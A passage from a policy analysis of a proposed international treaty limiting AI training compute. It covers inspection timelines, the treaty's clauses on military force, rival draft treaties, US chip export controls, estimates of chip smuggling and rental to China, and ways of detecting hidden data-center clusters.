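If the council agreed on the day it received the request, inspectors could enter about six days after the first complaint. At 40% utilisation, the 10,000 chips would have performed about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP by then, twice the legal maximum. A cluster of 100,000 chips would have performed 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about as much as training GPT-4 took. An accuser can save five days by skipping the request for an explanation and going straight to the council.

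Whether six days is too slow depends on how much training compute it takes to make a dangerous model. The drafters deliberately set the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold below the level at which they expected models to be dangerous. If the danger starts at 10²⁶ FLOP, a cluster of 10,000 chips would need more than nine months to reach it, leaving time for an inspection and for some sanctions to hurt. If better algorithms have lowered the dangerous level to 10²⁴ FLOP, the training run could finish before the accused government has to reply.

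The council's deliberations are the larger risk to the schedule. The draft sets deadlines for the accused but none for the council, so a member unwilling to refuse an inspection openly could keep asking for more information.

### Two governments to inspect, one to strike

The consensus rule in the MIRI agreement lets the United States and China each veto inspections of their own territory and of any state they want to protect. Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as their model for challenge inspections, but its voting rule is nearly the opposite. Under Article IX of the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member council (31 members) vote within twelve hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

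However, no member requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, even when governments publicly accused each other of keeping chemical weapons. A state that makes an accusation risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, and it may face an inspection in return. Even if the drafters copied the Convention's voting rule, members might not use it.

Article XII lets any member take protective action, without a vote or recommendation from the council, if it has "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the rules, or is about to. A single government can therefore decide to bomb a suspicious building, even though inspections are subject to a veto and two governments must agree before inspectors can look inside.

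This makes some sense, because if China vetoed an inspection of its own building, the United States could treat the veto as evidence and prepare a strike. China would know this in advance and might find it safer to let the inspectors in. Scher and colleagues add that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its survival requires. They would rather write down the conditions for force than leave governments to guess them.

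Every member has the same right, though, including members with unrelated disputes. If India and Pakistan both joined, either could claim credible evidence against a data center across the border and attack it under Article XII. The draft does not define "credible evidence" or require the attacker to show its evidence to anyone beforehand. Intelligence agencies can be wrong about what another country is doing even after years of study. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons programs that Iraq had ended long before.

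Another clause broadens the grounds for force by requiring members to assume that any unauthorised project that breaks the training limits aims at superintelligence. An attacker would therefore not have to prove what the project was for. The assumption would cover a university that ran an unreported job of 2 × 10²² FLOP, which would take about two weeks on a cluster of legal size. Bombing a university for that would be unreasonable, and the requirement of proportionality should rule it out.

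### The limits on force

The drafters treat protective action as a last resort. Members should first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Scher (2025) named much the same range of responses, from sanctions to destroying infrastructure, in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, an August talk about an earlier version of the treaty.

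Members may skip the milder steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". If a dangerous training run needs only a few weeks, a government that wanted to strike could nearly always invoke this exception by arguing that it had no time for sanctions.

Any force must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical". It may not use the attack to take territory or resources, change the government, or pursue wider military aims. At the start of the attack, or as soon as security allows, it must publish a statement giving the attack's purpose, the activities and equipment targeted, and the conditions under which the attack will stop, but it does not have to publish the evidence.

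The attack must end once the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has stopped, once the target has verifiably given up or destroyed its chips, or once the attacker itself decides that the threat is over. These conditions would make it harder to turn a raid on one building into a long war. A state under attack would also know how to stop the bombing, which is less clear in most wars.

The council reviews every protective action afterwards. If it finds that an attack was unnecessary, disproportionate or aimed at the wrong target, it can respond with the same measures it uses against other violations, including sanctions. But the draft does not exclude the attacker from this review. If a finding against the attacker counts as an ordinary council decision, it needs consensus, so the United States or China could block any finding against its own strikes. The review would then restrain smaller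 members but not the two states most able to destroy a large data center.

The drafters could reduce this problem without giving up the option of force. They could bar the attacker from voting on its own case and require it to show its evidence to a few uninvolved states within days. They could also allow non-emergency strikes only after the target had refused an inspection or an ally had blocked one. A great power might reject these terms, but it would also benefit from them, since they would apply to strikes on its own territory.

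### Whether the promise not to retaliate would hold

Members also promise not to treat a "measured" protective action as a provocation or respond to it with reprisals or sanctions. If governments kept this promise, the coalition could destroy an illegal cluster without starting a war.

The promise would probably matter most to bystanders. If the United States destroyed a hidden cluster in a small member state, that state's allies could cite the promise as a reason to stay out of the fight. The promise might also hold if a company or a military faction had built the cluster without the government's knowledge, because the government could then accept the strike or even privately welcome it.

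The promise not to retaliate is much less likely to hold when a government built the cluster itself. Having already broken the agreement, that government would lose little by breaking this promise too. An innocent government would have even more reason to retaliate, because the promise covers only attacks that meet the conditions of Article XII, and it would say that this one did not. No court or council could settle the question before the government had to decide on its response. Its citizens, having just seen foreign missiles hit their country, would be unlikely to wait for a review.

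States outside the agreement have made no such promise. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, concludes that if no member could switch off another's chips, great powers in the agreement would comply mainly to protect their reputations. That may be enough to make a government report its data centers on time, but it is a weak reason not to retaliate when attacked.

Scher and colleagues mention some options that depend less on restraint. The United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters that would let either country permanently disable the other's chips. They could require new chips to have locks that need regular approval from several countries, or keep important clusters in third countries, where others could confiscate them. The drafters left these measures out and kept to minimal methods of deterrence. The omitted measures would work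 only on chips that the coalition knows about, so it would still have only sanctions or force to use against a hidden cluster.

### How rival drafts compare

Most other proposals allow far more computing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions 10²⁵ FLOP as an example of a first ceiling. *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2023) and *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and others, 2025) both put the ceiling at 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison. The table converts limits on speed into numbers of H100s, assuming each chip performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

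| Draft | No training above | Oversight above | Largest cluster | Main response to a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 16 H100s outside monitored sites | Sanctions, then sabotage, seizure or strikes |
| Miotti, 2023 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | Not given | Reports to the Security Council |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP (example) | Not given | 100,000 H100s (example) | Seizure of chips, fines |
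| *A Narrow Path*, 2025 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10,000 H100s | Shutdowns, loss of licences, prosecution |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 100,000 H100s | Legal liability |

A ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP would have allowed every training run in Epoch AI's list of key findings, including Grok 4. Under *A Narrow Path*, the limit on clusters would restrict training more than the ceiling, because the largest legal cluster, at 40% utilisation, would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. It could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under ten months. The larger clusters that Aguirre would allow could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in under ten months.

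Higher limits are easier to enforce, because inspectors can ignore the many small clusters and look for a few large ones. They would also disrupt fewer businesses. But the highest limits would allow models trained with a thousand times as much computing as MIRI would allow, and nobody can yet show that such models are safe. MIRI's limits leave a wide margin for error, though inspectors would have to search for clusters small enough to fit in a large closet.

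Miotti's 2023 treaty sets the same ceiling as MIRI's agreement, 10²⁴ FLOP, but is stricter about existing models. It would have states prohibit the possession and use of any system above the ceiling, including GPT-4, which MIRI's agreement would let people keep using. It would also have each state prepare and regularly test an emergency plan for halting a training run in progress. MIRI could usefully add this provision, since a government that has practised cutting the power to a data center can stop its own companies faster than any council could.

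Al Ramiah and colleagues rely mostly on prevention, through chips that physically cannot exceed a limit, licences that expire, and export controls. Anyone who evades these measures would face fines and seizures. In Aguirre's plan, developers of dangerous systems would be liable for the harm they cause, even if they had not been careless, and several companies could share liability for one product. Developers of small, narrow or demonstrably safe systems would be exempt.

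Such penalties can work well on companies within reach of a court, but they do little against a government that runs its own cluster. Fines cannot make North Korea comply, and seizing chips there would take soldiers. Koopmanschap and Barten list no method in either plan for finding hidden clusters, so both plans depend on stopping illegal clusters at the point of sale.

*A Narrow Path* leaves much of the enforcement to national regulators, who would be independent of politicians. One critic doubted that a Chinese regulator could stay independent. A milder proposal, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), would require audits of models, information security and company governance above a threshold, but would not ban large training runs. More governments might sign it, but it would not stop a dangerous project that had passed its audits.

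### Revisions and criticism in 2026

In its summary of May 2026, MIRI kept the thresholds, the two-member council and the clause on force, and gave more attention to how governments might reach such a treaty. The United States and China could begin by promising not to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids and other critical infrastructure, and by tracking their own chips. Later they would warn each other of large training runs and test inspection methods together, and only then negotiate binding limits. Each would then have some experience of the other's honesty before having to rely on Article XII.

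*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) makes a more basic criticism of the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues at length that superintelligence would be catastrophic, but much less fully that a treaty is the best way to prevent it or that governments must adopt one now. The criticism applies less to the November agreement, whose drafters address several alternatives, such as waiting, relying on defensive technology or having AI do the safety research. But they say little about whether their own plan might make things worse, for example through a mistaken strike.

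Some supporters of a slower, controlled build-up of AI doubt that a long halt would last. One reported that such agreements often broke down in war games, but did not describe how. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement might fail, and that leaders might have to choose between tolerating a suspected secret project and abandoning the agreement to race against it.

Finke recommends that an agreement of this kind last for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out when members can safely raise the limit. None of the arms control and environmental treaties he surveyed sets conditions for the whole treaty to lapse, and the MIRI draft only sketches some, such as a scientific consensus that methods for controlling superintelligence work. A fixed period would give governments a clearer idea of what they were signing, but companies that expected the limit to rise could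 spend the last years preparing to race.

MIRI's draft treaty requires members to give twelve months' notice before leaving. Finke suggests four, because builders have completed a frontier data center in about that time. If a country outside the agreement began to catch up, members would need to be able to leave before its new data center was running. In an earlier study of 86 international agreements, 28% had notice periods of four months or less.

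The departing state must also use the longer twelve-month period to hand over or disable all its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It remains open to attack afterwards if it tries to build superintelligence. One reader asked what superpower would sign such terms. A drafter replied that he had little confidence in the details, but expected frightened governments to prefer supervised chips to none. A government that was no longer frightened would have a reason to say nothing instead of giving notice, since it would lose its chips within a year of giving notice but could otherwise keep them until someone noticed.

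## United States export controls on AI chips, and smuggling

Under the MIRI agreement, members would track every new AI chip from the factory onward and refuse to sell chips to outsiders. The United States has tried something similar against China since October 2022, when it began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips there. Its aim is narrower than a treaty's, because it wants to slow Chinese AI without limiting its own companies, and China never agreed to the controls. Still, the controls are the closest existing test of whether governments can keep AI chips from a determined buyer.

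### A supply chain with few suppliers

Chip factories, called fabs, use light to print circuits onto silicon wafers. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that print with it. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the world's most advanced processors.

An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make it. In the last step, advanced packaging, a factory mounts the processor and memory side by side on a shared base. TSMC dominates this step too, and Koopmanschap and Barten find no alternative of comparable scale or yield.

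Smugglers can steal finished chips but cannot make them. Even the richest buyers have to wait for chips. Factories, packaging lines and memory makers have all struggled to keep up with demand, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could build a secret fab for frontier AI chips today, or probably for some years.

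### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, and many never enter the United States. American law still covers them under the foreign direct product rule. The rule applies to certain foreign-made goods if they, or the essential equipment in the plant that made them, are the direct product of American technology or software. TSMC's plants use American machines. A dealer in Malaysia who wants to resell one of these chips to China therefore needs an American licence, even though neither party to the sale is American.

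A foreign company that breaks the rule risks fines and losing access to American technology. These penalties are a serious threat to a server maker or a fab, but not to a shell company that exists for six months.

American export controls normally exempt foreign products with only a small share of American parts. The US government has now removed that exemption for AI chips when the seller knows they will serve Chinese companies in large data centers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

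These controls work only while chipmakers depend on American technology and want to keep their access to it. The United States can do little in practice to stop a Chinese fab from selling to a Chinese customer. Under a treaty, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea would themselves commit to controlling the trade, so the United States would not have to impose its law on their companies.

### Four years of changing rules

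The Bureau of Industry and Security, the export control office of the US Commerce Department, issued the first rule on October 7, 2022. It restricted chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China that had slower links. The bureau closed that gap a year later with its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits. Treaty drafters should expect the same behaviour, since engineers can use any technical definition of a restricted chip to design one that falls outside it.

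Since November 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security has also required licences for sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever their offices are. It repeated this requirement in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. The repetition suggests that some sellers had not understood the requirement or had chosen to ignore it.

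In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration tried to extend the controls worldwide with its AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers. Eighteen close partners could buy chips freely, most other countries faced limits, and China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained barred from buying them. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

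Policy on direct sales to China has changed direction even more often. The United States stopped unlicensed H20 sales in April 2025, after China had imported almost $18 billion worth, and lifted the restriction in July. China then restricted H20 imports. In December 2025, President Donald Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) capped shipments of each such product to China at half the number shipped to American customers, and required buyers to screen anyone who used the chips remotely.

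Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found that H200 sales help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term but do not appear to weaken China's drive to make its own chips.

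The newest rule took effect on November 19, 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. They also need one to send chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. The rule will also make it harder for Chinese chip designers to have their processors made at foreign fabs.

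The bureau announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new rule. A former State Department official quoted in TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) called this unprecedented and took it as a sign that the Commerce Department had resisted the rule.

| Measure | Introduced | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
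| Licences for advanced chips sent to China | October 2022, tightened October 2023 | In force |
| Licences for Chinese-headquartered companies abroad | November 2023 | In force |
| Worldwide country tiers | January 2025 | Never enforced, now withdrawn |
| Licence requirement for the H20 | April 2025 | Lifted July 2025, before China restricted imports |
| Case-by-case licences for the H200 | January 2026 | About 40,000 chips delivered by November |
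| Licences for five more countries and for remote access | November 2026 | In force, with public comments due by January 19, 2027 |
| Chip Security Act, which would require location checks | Bill | Before Congress |

The United States made all these changes without asking any other state that depended on the controls. A treaty would make it harder for one member to sell exemptions, at least if the others had to agree to them, but its controls would be slower to tighten when a new loophole appeared.

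### Estimating how many chips got through

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, but the number could have been anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which has the most detailed later estimate, gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median is about a third of China's total AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

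Epoch AI estimated this number in two ways. It first added up the chips that had left the legal supply chain according to indictments and news reports, which came to about 280,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered the total, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had detected about 25% of the smuggling, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. The median estimate was about 530,000.

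The other calculation starts from the Chinese grey market:

chips smuggled = (number of vendors × chips sold per vendor) ÷ share of the trade that goes through vendors

For 2024, Epoch AI assumed that between 38 and 150 vendors each sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It estimated that roughly 82% of smuggled chips passed through such vendors. For example, if 75 vendors sold 1,600 chips each, they would sell 120,000 chips, which implies a total of about 146,000 smuggled chips. Over the two years, the full simulation gave a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

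The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because both depend on guesses about what investigators miss. The detection rate comes partly from studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to chip smuggling. The vendor method relies heavily on the CNAS model, so agreement between Epoch AI and CNAS is not independent confirmation either.

Trade statistics provide a separate check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports a wider gap for Taiwan, with China recording server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China.

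Part of that gap reflects record-keeping rather than smuggling, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sends them. The category also includes ordinary servers. The prices are stronger evidence of smuggling, since shipments from Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, far more than most ordinary servers cost. Nanos and colleagues conclude from their wider data that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At roughly 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100s, that would be 1.5 million H100s, close to the top of Epoch AI's range, though the figure from Nanos and colleagues extends into 2026.

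If Epoch AI's median is right, the leak is about 3%, three times the share of chips missing in the worst case described at the start. But the smuggled chips in China belong to many owners, who can't easily combine them. The controls have still kept most of the world's chips out of China, which is a success if the aim is to slow a rival, but a 3% leak could be too large for a treaty meant to stop anyone from training a forbidden model.

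### What the large cases involved

| Case | Chips allegedly diverted | H100-equivalents | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 | Co-founder charged in March 2026 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | Under investigation, denies smuggling |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 | Chief executive has pleaded not guilty |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | Plea deal |

These counts come from Epoch AI. In the largest case, prosecutors say that employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, sent $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. The indictment details $510 million worth reaching China in April and May 2025. Grunewald points out that the reported buyer, a company in Bangkok, would have needed over 100 megawatts of data center capacity to run everything it bought, when all of Thailand had a few hundred megawatts. Anyone who compared the orders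 with the buyer's electricity supply would have had reason to stop the shipments.

At the average price in the case, the $510 million would have bought about 16,000 chips, or 29,000 H100-equivalents. A single cluster of that size could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over three months. The charges became public ten months after the shipments. Officials had put a hold on sales to the buyer well before then, but some of the servers had already left. Epoch AI notes that detecting smuggling is easier than intercepting it, because one arrest can expose years of earlier deals. Such late detection is more useful to a prosecutor than it would be to a treaty body trying to stop a training run.

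The Megaspeed case shows how hard it is to count chips. Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request and found about 86,000. Nvidia told US officials it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had found substantially all of the missing chips in other warehouses, but has not said how many it found there.

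Nvidia was checking Megaspeed, one of its own large customers, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said there was no evidence of chip smuggling. Whatever investigators find, a treaty should not depend on a seller's own count.

Smaller deals can look like ordinary business. According to an account that Epoch AI quotes, one broker's $120 million order for a Chinese company was so large that Nvidia's rules required Nvidia staff to visit the site and check the installation. Chinese financing documents suggest that Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese developer, rents banned servers from a drone distributor that bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot AI disputes the documents.

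How much smuggling a treaty has to catch depends on its limits. Of the twelve diversion cases in Epoch AI's list, eleven involved more than sixteen H100-equivalents, the largest cluster that MIRI would leave unmonitored. The exception was a college student with six older chips. Only three reached 10,000. Inspectors enforcing a limit of 10,000 could concentrate on companies that place very large server orders, while MIRI's inspectors would also have to look for sellers who move a few dozen chips a month.

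### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can often avoid the risk of smuggling chips by renting them instead. A company based outside China buys the chips, installs them in a country such as Malaysia, and sells computing time over the internet. Megaspeed did this for Alibaba and others, and such rentals were generally legal until November 2026.

China may get more computing power from renting chips abroad than from smuggling them. A South China Morning Post report, cited in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), puts China's remote access to foreign computing at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could already add over 60% to China's AI computing. Grunewald estimates that smuggled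 and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing. These estimates are all uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives its own total with confidence only to within a factor of ten, partly because outsiders know so little about renting.

The November rule requires a licence once a data center, or several linked ones, provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000 whether it uses 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, so the measure avoids the problem with Miotti's 32-bit definition. The limit works out at about 750 H100s:

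12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750

At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would take about 39 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, MIRI's ceiling for any training run. A Chinese company could therefore exceed MIRI's ceiling while staying within the American limit. It could also rent from several unconnected data centers, although it would then have to coordinate the training run itself.

Suppliers reacted quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, that data center operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had paused loans. But the rule has gaps. It exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, and Chinese companies can still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

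Renting would be an easier problem for a treaty than smuggling, because the chips stay in a building that inspectors can visit and the operator knows who is paying for them.

### Checking a chip's location from afar

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that companies renting out its advanced chips would have to use a tool that verifies the location and identity of their users, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026). The Chip Security Act would legally require location checks on exported chips.

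One method, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes, uses the time a chip takes to answer a message. A server in a known place sends a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

greatest distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

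A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres of the server. It cannot be in southern China, about 2,600 kilometres away, because the message and reply would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler cannot make a distant chip seem near, because they can only delay its reply, which makes it seem farther away.

The secret key is the weak point, because a thief who extracts it can ship the chip to China and leave a cheap computer in Malaysia to answer in its place. Existing chips may not protect their keys well enough against a determined government. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip, in which case officials will know that something is wrong but not where the chip has gone.

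For now, inspectors could count the chips in each data center and install cameras, neither of which requires new technology. They would need access to the building, which the United States has to negotiate case by case but a treaty could guarantee. Remote checks would be most useful between visits.

### China's own chips

Tighter controls on foreign chips matter less as China makes more of its own. Chinese and foreign suppliers shipped about 2 million AI chips to buyers in China in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited in AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026). Huawei, China's leading designer, shipped 572,000, up 86% from a year earlier, while Nvidia shipped 678,000, down 44%. Few H200s had arrived under licence, so most of Nvidia's chips were presumably weaker models.

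*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) multiplies chip speed by volume and estimates that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Nvidia sells far more chips worldwide, and unit counts alone understate the gap because Huawei's chips are also slower.

The export controls account for much of this gap. Without EUV machines, Chinese fabs cannot economically print circuits as dense as TSMC's. Epoch AI also expects memory to hold China back, and does not expect China to close the gap this decade even if Chinese memory makers meet their expansion targets and Huawei delivers its planned chips. Huawei hopes to get around the limits of its fabs by stacking layers of circuitry, but it plans its first AI chip of this kind for 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to ship one.

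Fab capacity looks like a smaller problem. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, would have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It calculated that this could yield tens of millions of Huawei processors a year if SMIC made nothing else. Actual shipments are far lower, which is more consistent with a shortage of memory and too few working chips per wafer than with a shortage of fabs.

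China's chip production could undermine a treaty even though it is far behind Nvidia's. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that a large Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. If Colossus 2 is equivalent to 1.1 million H100s, the Huawei site is equivalent to about 77,000. It could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 38 days, using only chips that export controls cannot stop.

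### What would change if China joined

If China joined the treaty and enforced a ban on trading smuggled chips, smugglers would lose their largest and safest market. Selling the chips is not illegal inside China today, so vendors advertise online and reporters can telephone them. Chinese customs officials could also trace shipments that appear in China's import records but not in Malaysia's export records. Some trade would continue in secret, which would make estimates based on counting vendors less reliable.

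But the members would have to trust production inside China, where American law now has little effect. Koopmanschap and Barten propose following each chip from the fab through testing and packaging to a monitored building, and halting production at any fab where inspectors can't do this. In China, that would mean opening SMIC's advanced lines and the fabs Huawei is building for itself to inspectors. The same inspectors would need access to TSMC, Samsung and every other producer, since China would hardly accept foreigners in its fabs while Taiwan's and America's stayed closed.

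Fabs hold some of their owners' most valuable secrets, but inspectors don't need to learn how the machines work. They need to count wafers going in and finished chips coming out, check the serial numbers and make sure nothing leaves by another route. Because a producer could under-report its yield and hide the surplus, inspectors would also have to examine discarded chips.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that the export controls keep most chips in a few countries, which reduces the number of governments whose cooperation a treaty needs. But the controls have also given China a strong reason to build fabs, each of which would need inspectors. Selling China more chips might not have prevented this, if the Institute for Security and Technology is right that H200 sales have made little difference.

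Even a perfect system for new chips would not cover the ones that smugglers have already delivered to unknown addresses, but it would stop that stock from growing.

### Importing states and Chinese minerals

Countries that buy chips have reason to resent export controls they did not design. Under the 2025 tiers, Poland and Portugal faced limits that Germany and Spain did not, although all four belong to the European Union. Morrison Foerster notes that the Trump administration dropped the tiers amid protests from industry and American partners and allies.

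The November 2026 rule is open to a similar complaint. A Malaysian company now needs a licence to import advanced AI chips into Malaysia, but an American company building there does not, as long as the exporter files reports. The bureau justifies the licence by the risk of diversion, and the known cases support it. But the products in those cases came from Supermicro and Nvidia, which are American companies, and the rule puts the heaviest burden on businesses in the countries the products passed through. The bureau also warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions and tighter controls.

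Importing states might accept a treaty more readily if it applied the same limits to American companies as to theirs. It could also guarantee members computing time for medicine, science and business in monitored data centers, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised access to peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons. Without such an offer, the government of Indonesia or Brazil might see a safety agreement as little different from a cartel of countries that already have the chips.

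China can retaliate in ways that Malaysia cannot. It refines most of the world's rare earth metals, which manufacturers need for magnets, motors and precision equipment, including chipmaking machines. In October 2025, China announced controls that applied to foreign-made goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as American law applies to foreign-made chips. After Trump met Xi Jinping later that month, China suspended those controls for a year.

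In return, the United States suspended a new rule that extended its trade restrictions to companies at least half-owned by firms on its blacklists. The rule would have made it harder to hide behind subsidiaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) put it on hold until November 9, 2026, unless the government extended the suspension. China had used minerals as leverage to win this concession. A coalition that wanted to hold firm against China would first need its own mineral stockpiles and refineries, and refineries take years to build.

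### What production caps would cost

Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, MIRI's and Al Ramiah and colleagues', would also cap global chip production. Governments could enforce a cap at a handful of factories and halt production in an emergency. The cap would have to apply to total computing power, because a limit on the number of chips would encourage makers to build fewer, faster ones.

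Capital spending by five large technology companies exceeded $400 billion in 2025, and the International Energy Agency expected it to rise by another 75% in 2026, to about $700 billion, according to ABC News. That sum includes buildings, cooling and networks as well as chips. A cap would not cost the full amount, since companies would spend some of the money elsewhere, but the sum gives an idea of how much business depends on continued growth.

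Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and the memory makers would lose sales. Taiwan and South Korea would suffer more than larger economies, because chips make up so much of their exports. Construction firms would lose data center contracts, and investors who had paid for years of expected growth would lose much of that money.

A cap on AI chips would benefit some people. Memory makers have been moving production to AI parts, which has raised prices for consumer electronics, so a cap could make phones and laptops cheaper. Companies that already own large clusters would find them more valuable, because nobody could build many new ones. A start-up in Brazil would then have to rent from American companies that bought chips before the cap. Negotiators could reserve part of each year's permitted production for countries with few chips, or auction the right to buy new chips and share the proceeds, but the owners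 of existing clusters would still begin with a large advantage.

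## Finding a cluster that a state has hidden

Some AI chips would already be hidden when a treaty took effect. Smugglers have delivered several hundred thousand to China, mostly to buyers investigators have probably never identified, and any government could omit a building from its first declaration. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other two monitoring tasks, which are keeping declared chips to permitted work and tracking new chips from the factory.

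Their argument depends on what governments could do in the worst case. If inspectors stop trusting their instruments at a declared data center, they can have the operator cut power to the whole building. If chip tracking breaks down, governments can halt production, because so few factories make AI chips. Governments have no similar fallback for a hidden cluster, because they can't shut it down without knowing where it is.

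A lower limit on cluster size also makes the search harder, because a smaller cluster is harder to recognise and more ordinary buildings could hold one. Inspectors can watch a declared chip equally well whether the limit is 10,000 chips or sixteen, although watching more owners costs more. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare rely on satellites, and five on whistleblowers, but none assesses whether these methods would still work on small clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends following the chips instead of relying on finding the buildings, partly because secret buildings may be hard to detect.

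### Signs of a cluster at four sizes

AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a large cluster needs a lot of cooling equipment, which is usually outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* identifies data centers in satellite images by their cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. This combination distinguishes them from warehouses and factories, but it is less obvious in smaller data centers.

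| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling | What else draws similar power | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Many large cooling units | Smelters, large cryptocurrency mines | $3 billion |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Chemical plants, paper mills, university campuses | $300 million |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, cold-storage warehouses | $30 million |
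| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of mid-size businesses | $3 million |

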